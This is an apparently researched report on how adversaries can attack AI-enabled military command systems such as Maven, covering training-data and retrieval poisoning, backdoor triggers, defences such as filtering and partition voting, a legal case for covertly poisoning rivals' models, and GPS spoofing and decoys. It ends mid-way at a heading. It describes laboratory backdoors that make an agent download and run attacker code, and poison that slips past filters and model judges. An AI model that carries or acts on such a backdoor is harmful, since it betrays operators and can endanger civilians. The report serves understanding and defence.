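# Data provenance and decision latency as attack surfaces in AI-enabled command and control

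## What is AI-supported command, and where can it be attacked?

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over forces, together with the people and systems that support it. A headquarters gathers reports, assesses the situation, chooses a course of action, gives orders and monitors the results. In recent years several armed forces have adopted artificial intelligence for this work, chiefly in decision-support systems, which gather and analyse data and propose options to a human who decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the Maven Smart System in the United States, Delta in Ukraine, Gospel and Lavender in Israel, and experiments in China.

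They define such a system by six functions. It takes in data of every kind and organises them into a knowledge base, produces information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares the knowledge base with others, and connects directly to older systems so nobody has to retype anything. These functions are convenient, but they also mean that a false report can travel a long way before a person handles it.

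An attack surface is the set of points at which an adversary can influence a system. In AI-supported command, it includes the computers and radio links, as well as the ships and trucks the sensors observe, the public websites the software takes data from, and the attention of the people at the screens.

### One report from sensor to action

Suppose that a drone films a truck beside a road, in an area where the enemy moves missile launchers. The report of that truck passes through eight stages. The later ones follow the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, as CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, sets them out in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

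1. Collection: the drone's camera records the truck. A radar satellite may catch it too, or a receiver that picks up its radio.
2. Transmission: a radio or satellite link carries the video to a headquarters, along with the time and the position that the drone's navigation receiver supplied.
3. Fusion: software combines reports from several sources into one estimate. It matches the video with the radar return and the intercepted signal, and works out whether they concern one truck or three.
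4. Classification: a computer-vision model, which has learned from labelled images, marks the truck as a probable launcher. On a Maven screen a yellow box appears around it.
5. Recommendation: an algorithm ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike the truck, by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. Human review: an analyst checks the label against the video and whatever else the screen offers.
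7. Authorisation: an officer with the power to do so approves the strike or refuses it. Under staged authority, the rules would vary how much the system may do without this step.
8. Action: a unit receives the order and carries it out, and sensors watch the effect, which starts the chain again.

The analyst at the sixth stage sees what the previous five stages produced. She can look at the truck and ask whether it is a launcher, but she is much less likely to notice that its position is wrong or that fusion has merged two trucks into one, because the screen presents the position and the number of trucks as settled. The commander is even further removed from the early stages. National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* makes the related argument that AI systems filter information and so shape which options commanders see. If that is right,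 an adversary who influences an early stage may be able to keep the better option off the commander's list without changing the commander's mind.

### Maven and Agent Network

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The platform that grew out of the project, the Maven Smart System, puts many feeds on one map, labels and tracks objects, recommends weapons and lets the user order a strike without switching programs. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a journalist's count cited by CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. A language model, until now Anthropic's Claude, answers questions in ordinary English and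 looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that Maven does work that used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the time from sensor to weapon has fallen from hours to minutes or less. The old process was slow, but each manual transfer gave someone a chance to notice that something looked wrong. A single platform removes most of those chances.

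The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from exercises of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Figures from the 2026 war with Iran are larger but less precise. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days. These figures count targets, hours or staff, but none gives the share of targets that analysts identified correctly. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour but offers no error rate, so the claim should carry little weight until somebody publishes one.

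Maven's use is still spreading. In September 2026, a senior official told the conference that Harper covered that users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Since 1 October, every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, can get accounts on any applicable network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The earlier licence covered only certain units and a single secret network. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. No official confirmation that the Pentagon met this deadline appears to be public.

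Agent Network is newer, and much less is known about it. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced it on 25 June 2026. An agent here is software that carries out a task for a user over many steps, such as repeatedly running a search and acting on the results. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. An agent would therefore search unprompted and present options, whereas a Maven user picks out a detection and builds a response to it. The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The first uses concern military decision-making and predictive targeting. Units are to share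 one network of agents instead of each building its own, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

The project is best treated as early-stage. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, describes it on its own site as development and experimentation, and no public account of its performance in the field seems to exist. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a Pentagon intelligence-security official outside the project called tracking how every agent performs a major challenge, and it concludes that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. It also cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues from complexity theory that a language model does a bounded amount of computation for each word-piece it produces and must therefore fail on tasks that need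 more. That limit is theoretical, and nobody has shown how close these agents are to it.

### Four properties of data

People often call data "good" or "trusted" without specifying which of four distinct properties they mean. The truck can illustrate all four.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who or what changed it, and when. For the drone video, the record would list the aircraft, the time of filming, the relay that carried the footage and the version of the model that drew the box.

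Data have integrity if no one has altered them without authorisation. If an intruder on the relay replaces the truck's coordinates with those of a farmhouse, the report loses its integrity, even though the picture is still accurate.

A report is accurate if it matches the world. If the launcher is a plywood decoy, a report of a real launcher is false, even if the camera records the decoy faithfully and the link delivers every bit unchanged.

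Data are current if they still describe the world when somebody uses them. A report that correctly places a launcher in a clearing at nine o'clock is out of date by eleven if the launcher has driven off and a civilian lorry stands there instead.

A safeguard for one property may not protect another. For example, a mathematical check that detects the altered coordinates will not detect the plywood launcher or the two-hour-old video.

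### Latency, window and load

Decision latency, *L*, is the time from an event to the action taken in response, including human review. It is the sum of the durations of the eight stages. The decision window, *W*, is the time within which an action can still achieve its purpose. The response comes in time only when *L* ≤ *W*.

Faster software changes the make-up of *L* as well as its size. In an invented example, the machine stages take two hours and human review takes ten minutes, so review accounts for about 8 per cent of the total. If faster software cuts the machine stages to two minutes, the same ten minutes of review account for about 83 per cent, and people looking to save more time will want to cut the review.

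Cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory. Maven was originally justified as a way to reduce this load, because people who watch video for a whole shift get tired and miss things. People also cannot go back to checking everything by eye. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Software therefore has to choose what people see, and the remaining cognitive load comes from judging those choices.

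In an invented example, a harbour-watch cell of two operators and a watch officer, who has the authority to act, guards the entrance to a naval port. The cell has a coastal radar, cameras, and a receiver for the identity signals that ships broadcast. A decision-support system combines data from all three and proposes responses, from a radio call to the use of weapons. The system detects a boat 10 nautical miles away, approaching at 30 knots (nautical miles per hour). The cell has 20 minutes to respond before the boat arrives.

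### What an adversary can reach

A good deal of the attack surface lies outside any network that a password protects.

Public data are the first attack surface to consider because modern systems take in so much of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list social media, material pulled from the internet and commercially bought feeds among the inputs of a decision-support system, alongside the usual sensor and intelligence reports. Anyone can post to some of these sources. Developers also often train models on public datasets, so the same openness can affect a model before it is fielded. Data poisoning means placing corrupted examples in a model's training data, and Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) treats public datasets and web scraping as routes for it. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States covertly poison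 its rivals' military AI, though the proposal is not evidence that such an attack has happened.

An adversary also decides what its own forces look like and when they transmit. Camouflage nets, decoys and radio silence are older than computers, and they work at the first stage of the chain, before any data reaches the software's safeguards.

The radio spectrum is open to anyone with a transmitter in range. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, while spoofing sends false signals that a sensor or receiver accepts as real. Poland recorded 1,908 cases of interference with satellite navigation in October 2024 and 2,732 in January 2025, according to a European Union document cited by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The cases are counted by aircraft identifier each month, so they measure how many aircraft met interference and give little indication of how many attackers there were. The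 figures show that the spectrum is within attackers' reach, but not that anyone has used it to mislead an AI system.

An adversary that moves first also sets the tempo, by choosing when to act and how many things happen at once. It can wait until a watch changes, or send twenty boats where the harbour cell expects one. It can do either without knowing how the software works.

Other attacks need access, whether through theft, trickery or an insider. An attacker could gain it through a supplier, since a hostile change made inside an outside firm would reach the military as an ordinary update. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Undersecretary Emil Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor. The dispute was about contract terms, and nobody in it alleged sabotage, but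 it showed how much of Maven's language capability depended on a single outside firm. Attackers can also target databases, because someone with permission to edit a target list or a map can redirect the whole chain by changing one entry.

User accounts may be the easiest target, since there are now more than 100,000 of them and any holder can fall for a phishing message. Each account gives access only to the domains its owner has permission to use, which limits the damage. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that they suspected such a hasty rollout had left many security flaws, but described no breach.

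Agents blur the line between outsiders and insiders. An agent that reads incoming intelligence and has permissions on operational systems combines text from outsiders with an insider's access.

### Is the weakness new in kind?

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), written in partnership with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist, makes the fullest published case that attacks on AI-supported command add nothing fundamentally new to existing cyber risks. The routes of attack it lists are stealing a model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), poisoning training data, blinding or spoofing sensors, cutting data relays, and wrecking cables, satellites and data centres. The consequences do change, because once a command depends on AI, interference with data, models or computers can damage its ability to see, decide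 and act under pressure.

Kunertova expects harm to arise in two ways. Compressed timelines strain the people who decide, and a flood of noisy data makes this worse. The systems also grow so complex that they fail by themselves, and a command may be unable to tell an enemy's interference from an accident. She considers the human more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. Her argument rests on informed judgement rather than measured attacks, drawing on expert interviews, a survey of trends, scenarios and one off-the-record workshop in Washington.

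Two kinds of finding would count against the claim that attacks on AI-supported command are "nothing new in kind". The first would be an attack in which a model learns what an enemy wanted it to learn even though every ordinary cyber safeguard holds, with no intruder on the network, no stolen account and no altered code. Kunertova could answer, correctly, that spies have always planted false papers for enemy analysts to find. But a staff that discovers a forged paper can withdraw it and reread whatever relied on it, whereas a trained model mixes the traces of all its examples together in its weights, so nobody can simply remove one. If tests showed that access controls, software patches and clean backups neither detect nor cure such an attack, the claim would be a poor guide to what defenders should buy.

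Kunertova's claim that the consequences grow would also weaken if evidence showed that commands that lost their AI could carry on by older methods with little loss of performance. She recommends that NATO keep rehearsed secondary systems for passing information. The XVIII Airborne Corps figures make an easy return to older methods doubtful, because twenty people cannot do by hand the work that once occupied two thousand.

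## How can an adversary corrupt training data?

A machine-learning model learns from examples, such as labeled images of missile launchers. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights until its answers match the labels, so anyone who controls some of the examples has some influence over what the model learns. The danger depends on how many examples the attacker needs, whether later training undoes the damage, and how the attacker could reach a military's data. Nearly all the evidence on such attacks comes from laboratories, and no confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military model's training data appears to be public.

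### Wrong labels, hidden triggers and correct labels

Label flipping is the simplest method. The attacker changes the labels and leaves the images alone. Suppose the harbour-watch cell's cameras rely on a model trained on pictures of vessels, and someone at the labelling firm marked the attack boats as fishing boats. The model learns the wrong label for attack boats and applies it when a real one appears. The attacker needs write access to the labels, which an insider or a contractor would have, but doesn't need to know how the model works.

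A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. For example, the attacker adds pictures of attack boats with an orange stripe on the bow to the training data and mislabels only those as fishing boats. The model learns to recognise attack boats correctly unless they have the stripe. The attacker has to control some pictures as well as their labels, and must later show the trigger to the sensor, in this case by painting the stripe on a real boat.

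Poisoning also works with correctly labelled examples. The attacker supplies real pictures of fishing boats that carry the stripe, each labelled as a fishing boat. A person who checks the labels against the pictures finds no errors, yet the model may learn to treat the stripe as a sign of a fishing boat. This is harder to achieve because the model can already recognise a fishing boat by its hull, so the stripe adds little information. However, the attacker does not need access to the labels.

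Developers usually test a model by counting its correct answers on examples kept out of training. Crude label flipping shows up in such a test. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, cites research in which poisoning 3 per cent of the training data cut accuracy by 11 per cent. A narrower attack may barely change accuracy. If 50 of 10,000 test pictures show attack boats and the model misses all 50, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. A backdoor may not lower accuracy at all, since no test picture carries the stripe that triggers it. And if the test pictures come from the same corrupted archive, the flipped labels count as correct answers. Separate scores for each type of vessel, checked against independent labels, would expose the flipping, but they would expose the backdoor only if the tester happened to try the right trigger.

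### The 250-document study

Developers first train large language models on an enormous body of mostly public text, a stage called pretraining, and then on smaller sets they select more carefully. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of writing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

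The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each model received about 20 tokens, or word-pieces, of text per parameter, so the largest processed over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every set-up three times, producing 72 models.

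Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The team wanted the model to learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining through perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

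With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes finished training with increases above 200. With 100, no model reliably acquired the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

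The pattern held in two further tests. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller dataset, so that a model would comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

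Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. It is also easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-theft routine in a frontier model. ExecutiveGov's summary, that 250 documents can compromise a model "of any size", goes beyond what Souly and colleagues tested.

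Anthropic adds that an attacker's main problem is getting a chosen document into the training set, rather than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

### What the follow-ups of 2026 found

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a public website would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They then simulated planted comments in copies of those pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates give an attacker about a 0.13 per cent chance per page of getting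 a comment into the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents there would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The estimate depends on one open set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

Graf and colleagues biased small models by training them on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, but most of the effect faded after fine-tuning on clean data. When planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, ranked the favoured company higher in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a model trained without it. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. Larger models retained proportionally less of the effect than smaller ones.

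Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. All training after pretraining used clean data, including examples of safe behaviour. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when triggered by a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could easily occur in a user's own request, so the attacker would not have to plant anything once the agent was in use.

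When 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the mid-sized model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The most effective poison was ordinary technical prose that stated the rule as a fact. Imitation conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached only 3.2 per cent in the largest model. Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning, since after pretraining the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3 per cent.

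The two teams measured different things, which may explain why they disagree about the effect of model size. A fixed command tied to a specific trigger may survive later training that never mentions it, whereas a general preference between companies can change with every answer the model is trained on. Neither team tested a model close in size to those the Pentagon buys.

The October experiment also gives reason to doubt that 250 documents would be enough for a working attack on a military system. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the backdoor fired on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single run. The 0.1 per cent dose was about half a million documents, 200 times as many. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to plant that many. Larger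 models may need fewer documents.

### Poisoning the documents a model searches

Many language models draw on a collection of documents as well as their weights. When a user asks a question, software searches the collection and gives the model the question along with any passages that seem relevant. An attacker who gets a false document into the collection can change the answer to the next query without retraining the model. The attacker needs access to either the collection or a public source that it copies automatically. The false document must also rank high enough in the search for the model to receive it.

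Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, stresses that the person who reads a model's answer may never see the document behind it. He also warns that analysts and AI systems increasingly consult the same public sources, such as Wikipedia. An analyst who checks a model's claim against Wikipedia may find it confirmed because the model got it from the same page. But once someone finds the false document, the staff can delete it and repeat the search to get a clean answer.

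The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, is the best-known real-world campaign of this kind. ExecutiveGov reports that a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described the network's coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda, and that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found that popular chatbots cite domains associated with the network. Hershkovitz reports that the network has also placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it as training text.

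A citation shows that a chatbot's search reached one of the network's pages. It does not show that the chatbot repeated a false claim, since an answer may cite a page to reject it. It also does not show how often users receive propaganda, or that the material changed any model's weights. The campaign is good evidence that an adversary can reach public chatbots through search, but weak evidence of successful training-data poisoning. It is not direct evidence about a military collection whose managers choose their sources.

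### Which military models could an attacker reach?

Commercial language models are the most exposed because they are pretrained on public text. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon offers such models to its staff through a platform called GenAI.mil. Maven has also relied on one, Claude. An attacker could poison these models by publishing text online, without access to either platform. But the poisoned text has to be online when the developer collects its data and get past the developer's filters, its effect has to survive later training, and the trigger has to appear in military use. The last condition is easier to meet if the trigger is an everyday word or path, like the one Hu and colleagues chose.

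An image model's vulnerability to poisoning depends heavily on where its training images came from. The Lieber Institute article that proposes poisoning as a weapon describes the United States as particularly vulnerable because its military and related applications rely on open, commercial and foreign-derived datasets, but it gives no figures for how many systems this affects. Hershkovitz cites manipulations of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large public collection of images and captions, to show that small changes to widely used sources can enter training sets.

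A model that a military trains entirely on its own drone video or sonar recordings is much harder to corrupt. Posting material on the web doesn't affect it, so an attacker has to recruit an insider, compromise a labelling contractor or break into the archive. However, developers often take a general model trained on public images and fine-tune it on non-public ones, which gives only partial protection.

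An adversary can also corrupt a closed archive without breaking into it. ExecutiveGov cites an example from West Point's Modern War Institute, in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in the images used for training. If a country's tanks carried a conspicuous marking at every peacetime exercise and lost it when war started, foreign models might learn to rely on the marking, even though every label in the archive was correct. This argument remains theoretical, and a model trained on varied images from many places would probably depend less on any one marking.

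| Target | What the attacker must control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial language model | Public text, before the developer collects it | Laboratory, on models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Image model trained on open or purchased data | A public dataset, its labels or its supplier | Demonstrations on public datasets; argument for military systems |
| Model trained on a closed sensor archive | An insider, a contractor, or the look of the attacker's own vehicles | Argument |
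| Searched document collection | The collection or a source it copies | Chatbots' citations of Pravda domains; argument for military collections |

### Filtering, voting and retraining

The obvious defence is to remove poisoned examples before training, which works against conspicuous attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on an older backdoor triggered by a made-up word. One filter looked for unusual word frequencies, the other used a language model as a judge, and both caught every poisoned example.

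The researchers' own attack got past the same filters. They told one language model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. Then they deleted every answer that visibly referred to the target. The remaining answers, on matters such as converting temperatures, looked innocent and were mostly correct, yet other models fine-tuned on them expressed the same admiration. Even a judge given the target and the exact method caught less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples. Having another model reword every answer did not reliably stop the attack. When fine-tuned on the reworded answers, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 60 per cent of its answers to questions about its favourites, compared with 80 per cent when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data.

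Unlike the 250-document attack, this attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, which was 100 per cent in the main experiments. An attacker would need to supply most of a fine-tuning set, which a dishonest contractor could do but a stranger posting comments could not. However, smaller amounts of poison can escape detection. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a set with about 2 per cent poison, and most configurations found none of it.

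Defenders can also check a finished model by questioning it. Draganov and colleagues found that direct questions about a model's preferences raised suspicion in every test of the plain attack, but also in 30 per cent of tests on a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the model showed the preference only in response to a trigger.

Another approach accepts that some poison will get in and limits what it can do. Levine and Feizi introduced it for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). The developer divides the training data into separate partitions, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Adding one poisoned example affects only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has *V*₁ votes and the runner-up *V*₂, then *k* poisoned examples cannot change the result as long as

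*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1.

The factor of two is there because a switched vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. Suppose 101 models classify the boat and vote 70 to 31 for "attack boat". The margin is 39, so 19 poisoned examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, the method guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images.

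*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the idea to language models. In its tests, voting cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. Voting requires running many models for every answer, which adds delay. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the delay by retraining only part of each model, but this weakened the guarantee.

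*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that voting assumes poisoned examples are few compared with the whole dataset. Under the formula, a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a margin of 501 votes, and so at least 501 separately trained models. No developer could afford that for the pretraining of a large language model. It may be affordable for a small image classifier, but rare targets are still a problem. If an archive holds 80 pictures of a certain launcher and the developer splits it into 101 partitions, some of the models will never have seen that launcher.

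Voting can also protect the document collections that a model searches. Ghitu and Wicker describe an earlier method in which the model answers from each document separately and software combines the answers, so that one false document has little effect on the result. A network that publishes the same claim on many sites would weaken this defence, because each copy would count as another vote for the claim.

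The most reliable way to fix a poisoned model is to discard its weights and train again on trusted data. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, models that were never poisoned never issued the malicious command. Training the poisoned model further on clean data was much less reliable, since it left their strongest backdoor almost intact. But retraining a large model is very expensive, and a military that buys a commercial model cannot order the developer to do it. The developer must also know which data to trust, and a signed dataset helps only to the extent that the signer checked its contents.

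In the October experiment, the attacker broke into nothing, and clean training did not repair the model. This counts against Kunertova's "nothing new in kind", at least for small models in a laboratory. In Kunertova's favour, Hu and colleagues recommend ordinary safeguards for the moment when an agent acts, such as isolating it from other systems, limiting its permissions and asking a person to approve risky commands. Those measures could stop a forbidden download. They would be less effective against a model that labels an attack boat as a fishing boat, because the system is supposed to produce labels.

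### Poisoning as a lawful weapon

In the Lieber Institute article, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, bases the proposal on Title 50 of the US Code. Title 50 defines covert action as activities to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without open acknowledgement of the American role, and it requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti argues that corrupting a rival's reconnaissance or targeting model fits this definition, and that intelligence agencies could do it in peacetime with technical support from the military. He cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for that division of labour.

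Conti would apply the principles of the law of armed conflict to such operations in peacetime as a matter of policy, though he does not claim that the law binds them then. Distinction would require planners to target only models that serve military purposes, such as one that identifies vehicles, and leave civilian systems alone. Proportionality would require them to design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Necessity would require the poison to bring a concrete military advantage. He says only that poisoning may raise the likelihood of misidentification.

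The main objection is that poisoned data can harm civilians. Someone who posts poisoned text or images in public cannot choose who trains on them. The same files may reach a hospital's software, an ally's army or the attacker's own contractors, so the attacker has not separated military targets from civilian ones, which the legal principle of distinction requires. Hershkovitz cites a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, as evidence that small changes to medical data can misdirect treatment. Even poison that stays inside a military model can kill civilians, since a system that no longer recognises American vehicles may fire at something else. Conti concedes that a misidentification could lead to physical destruction, and that the rival might then blame the United States. The harm would probably occur during a war, when the law that he treats as optional in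 peacetime does apply. Approval under Title 50 would settle the operation's legality only under American law.

Conti's answer is to use a narrow trigger, and the experiments give him some support. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned issued the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples when the trigger was absent. But the same backdoor also responded to file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so an attacker cannot be certain which inputs will activate it. Conti's case is stronger for poison that an insider places directly in a closed military archive, where few civilians would use the data. He says that planting a compromised engineer there is the method most likely to succeed, but also the hardest and riskiest.

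## How can live sensor and intelligence data mislead the system?

A model trained on clean data still depends on the data it receives in use. An adversary who cannot reach the training set can give the finished system something false to observe, and the resulting report may pass through every later stage unaltered. The adversary can send false radio signals, build objects that deceive a sensor, plant forged material in open sources, or hide instructions to a language model inside a document. False signals are well documented in war and commercial shipping, but evidence about hidden instructions comes almost entirely from experiments.

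### False positions at sea

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint satellite signals. The civilian signals usually carry no encryption or authentication, so a stronger transmitter nearby can imitate them. The receiver then calculates a wrong position with no sign of a fault. Jamming is easier to notice because the receiver loses its position.

At sea, the error spreads through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which supplies the identity signals that the harbour cell receives. International rules require passenger ships and all ships above 300 gross tons to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course. The transmitter takes the position from the ship's satellite receiver, so if that receiver is spoofed, the ship broadcasts a false position without the crew knowing. A crew can also deliberately broadcast a false position while the receiver is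 working correctly.

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is. They took AIS records of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025 and predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading. They flagged a report if it lay more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. They counted an episode only if they had flagged at least 70 per cent of a ship's reports over 30 minutes. They then looked for places where many unrelated ships had episodes at once, because a regional transmitter affects every receiver within range, while a broken transponder affects one ship.

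The study found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes. The episodes clustered in 31 persistent zones, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. Independent reports of spoofing exist for 13 of the 31. Georgia Tech released the study on 29 September 2026, and it is due to appear at a 2027 security conference, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

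One zone lay in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* describes how the ship seemed to her navigators to have jumped hundreds of miles south. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false tracks there in January, months before the accident.

The war with Iran produced a more suggestive case. On 10 March 2026, tracking data began to show ships off the United Arab Emirates in long straight lines, as if sailing towards the Strait of Hormuz, though none was on that course. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking service MarineTraffic identified the false tracks by comparing them with the ships' reported headings and with other movements at the same time. A naval information centre counted more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in the region within 24 hours. *The Strait of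 Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, a press release from the tracking company Pole Star Global, reports suspicious positions for 231 of 3,396 ships, including a tanker supposedly travelling at 102 knots.

A headquarters that took those lines at face value would have seen a convoy forming, but nobody has established who sent the signals or why. The Greek newspaper To Vima's *Παρεμβολές GPS* (2026), relaying the BBC, cites an analyst who suspects Iran. It also raises the possibility that American forces were interfering with navigation to protect themselves from drones, which would make the false convoy a side effect of air defence. Ship-tracking data cannot settle the question, because AIS records the position a receiver calculated and not the signal it received. Some apparent spoofing may instead be faulty data, which is a possible explanation for the ships that the detection tool in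 *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) flagged around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale. The field evidence shows that false positions are common in and around war zones, but not that a military AI system has acted on one.

### Objects that deceive a sensor

Hudson (2022), in the *Washington Post* article *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system*, reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers that looked real through Russian drone cameras. Ukrainian officials said the copies drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks, though Ukraine benefits from that claim. The decoys apparently deceived people, and nothing suggests that software chose the targets. Still, a classifier trained to recognize launchers from above has no obvious advantage over a drone operator when the copy is good.

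Image classifiers can also fail in ways that people don't. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a stop sign altered with a few black and white stickers. A driver could still read it, but the classifier took it for a speed-limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. The researchers designed the stickers with full access to the classifier, which an enemy would rarely have. An enemy would also have to cope with a camera several kilometres up, at an unknown angle and in any weather.

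Arif (2025), writing in the Australian defence journal The Forge, expects similar attacks on radar, sonar and reconnaissance images, and warns that they could lead forces to fire on their own side. She argues this without giving measurements. The evidence for military sensors therefore consists of the successful use of old-fashioned decoys in war and of computed patterns in civilian laboratories.

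### Forged material in open sources

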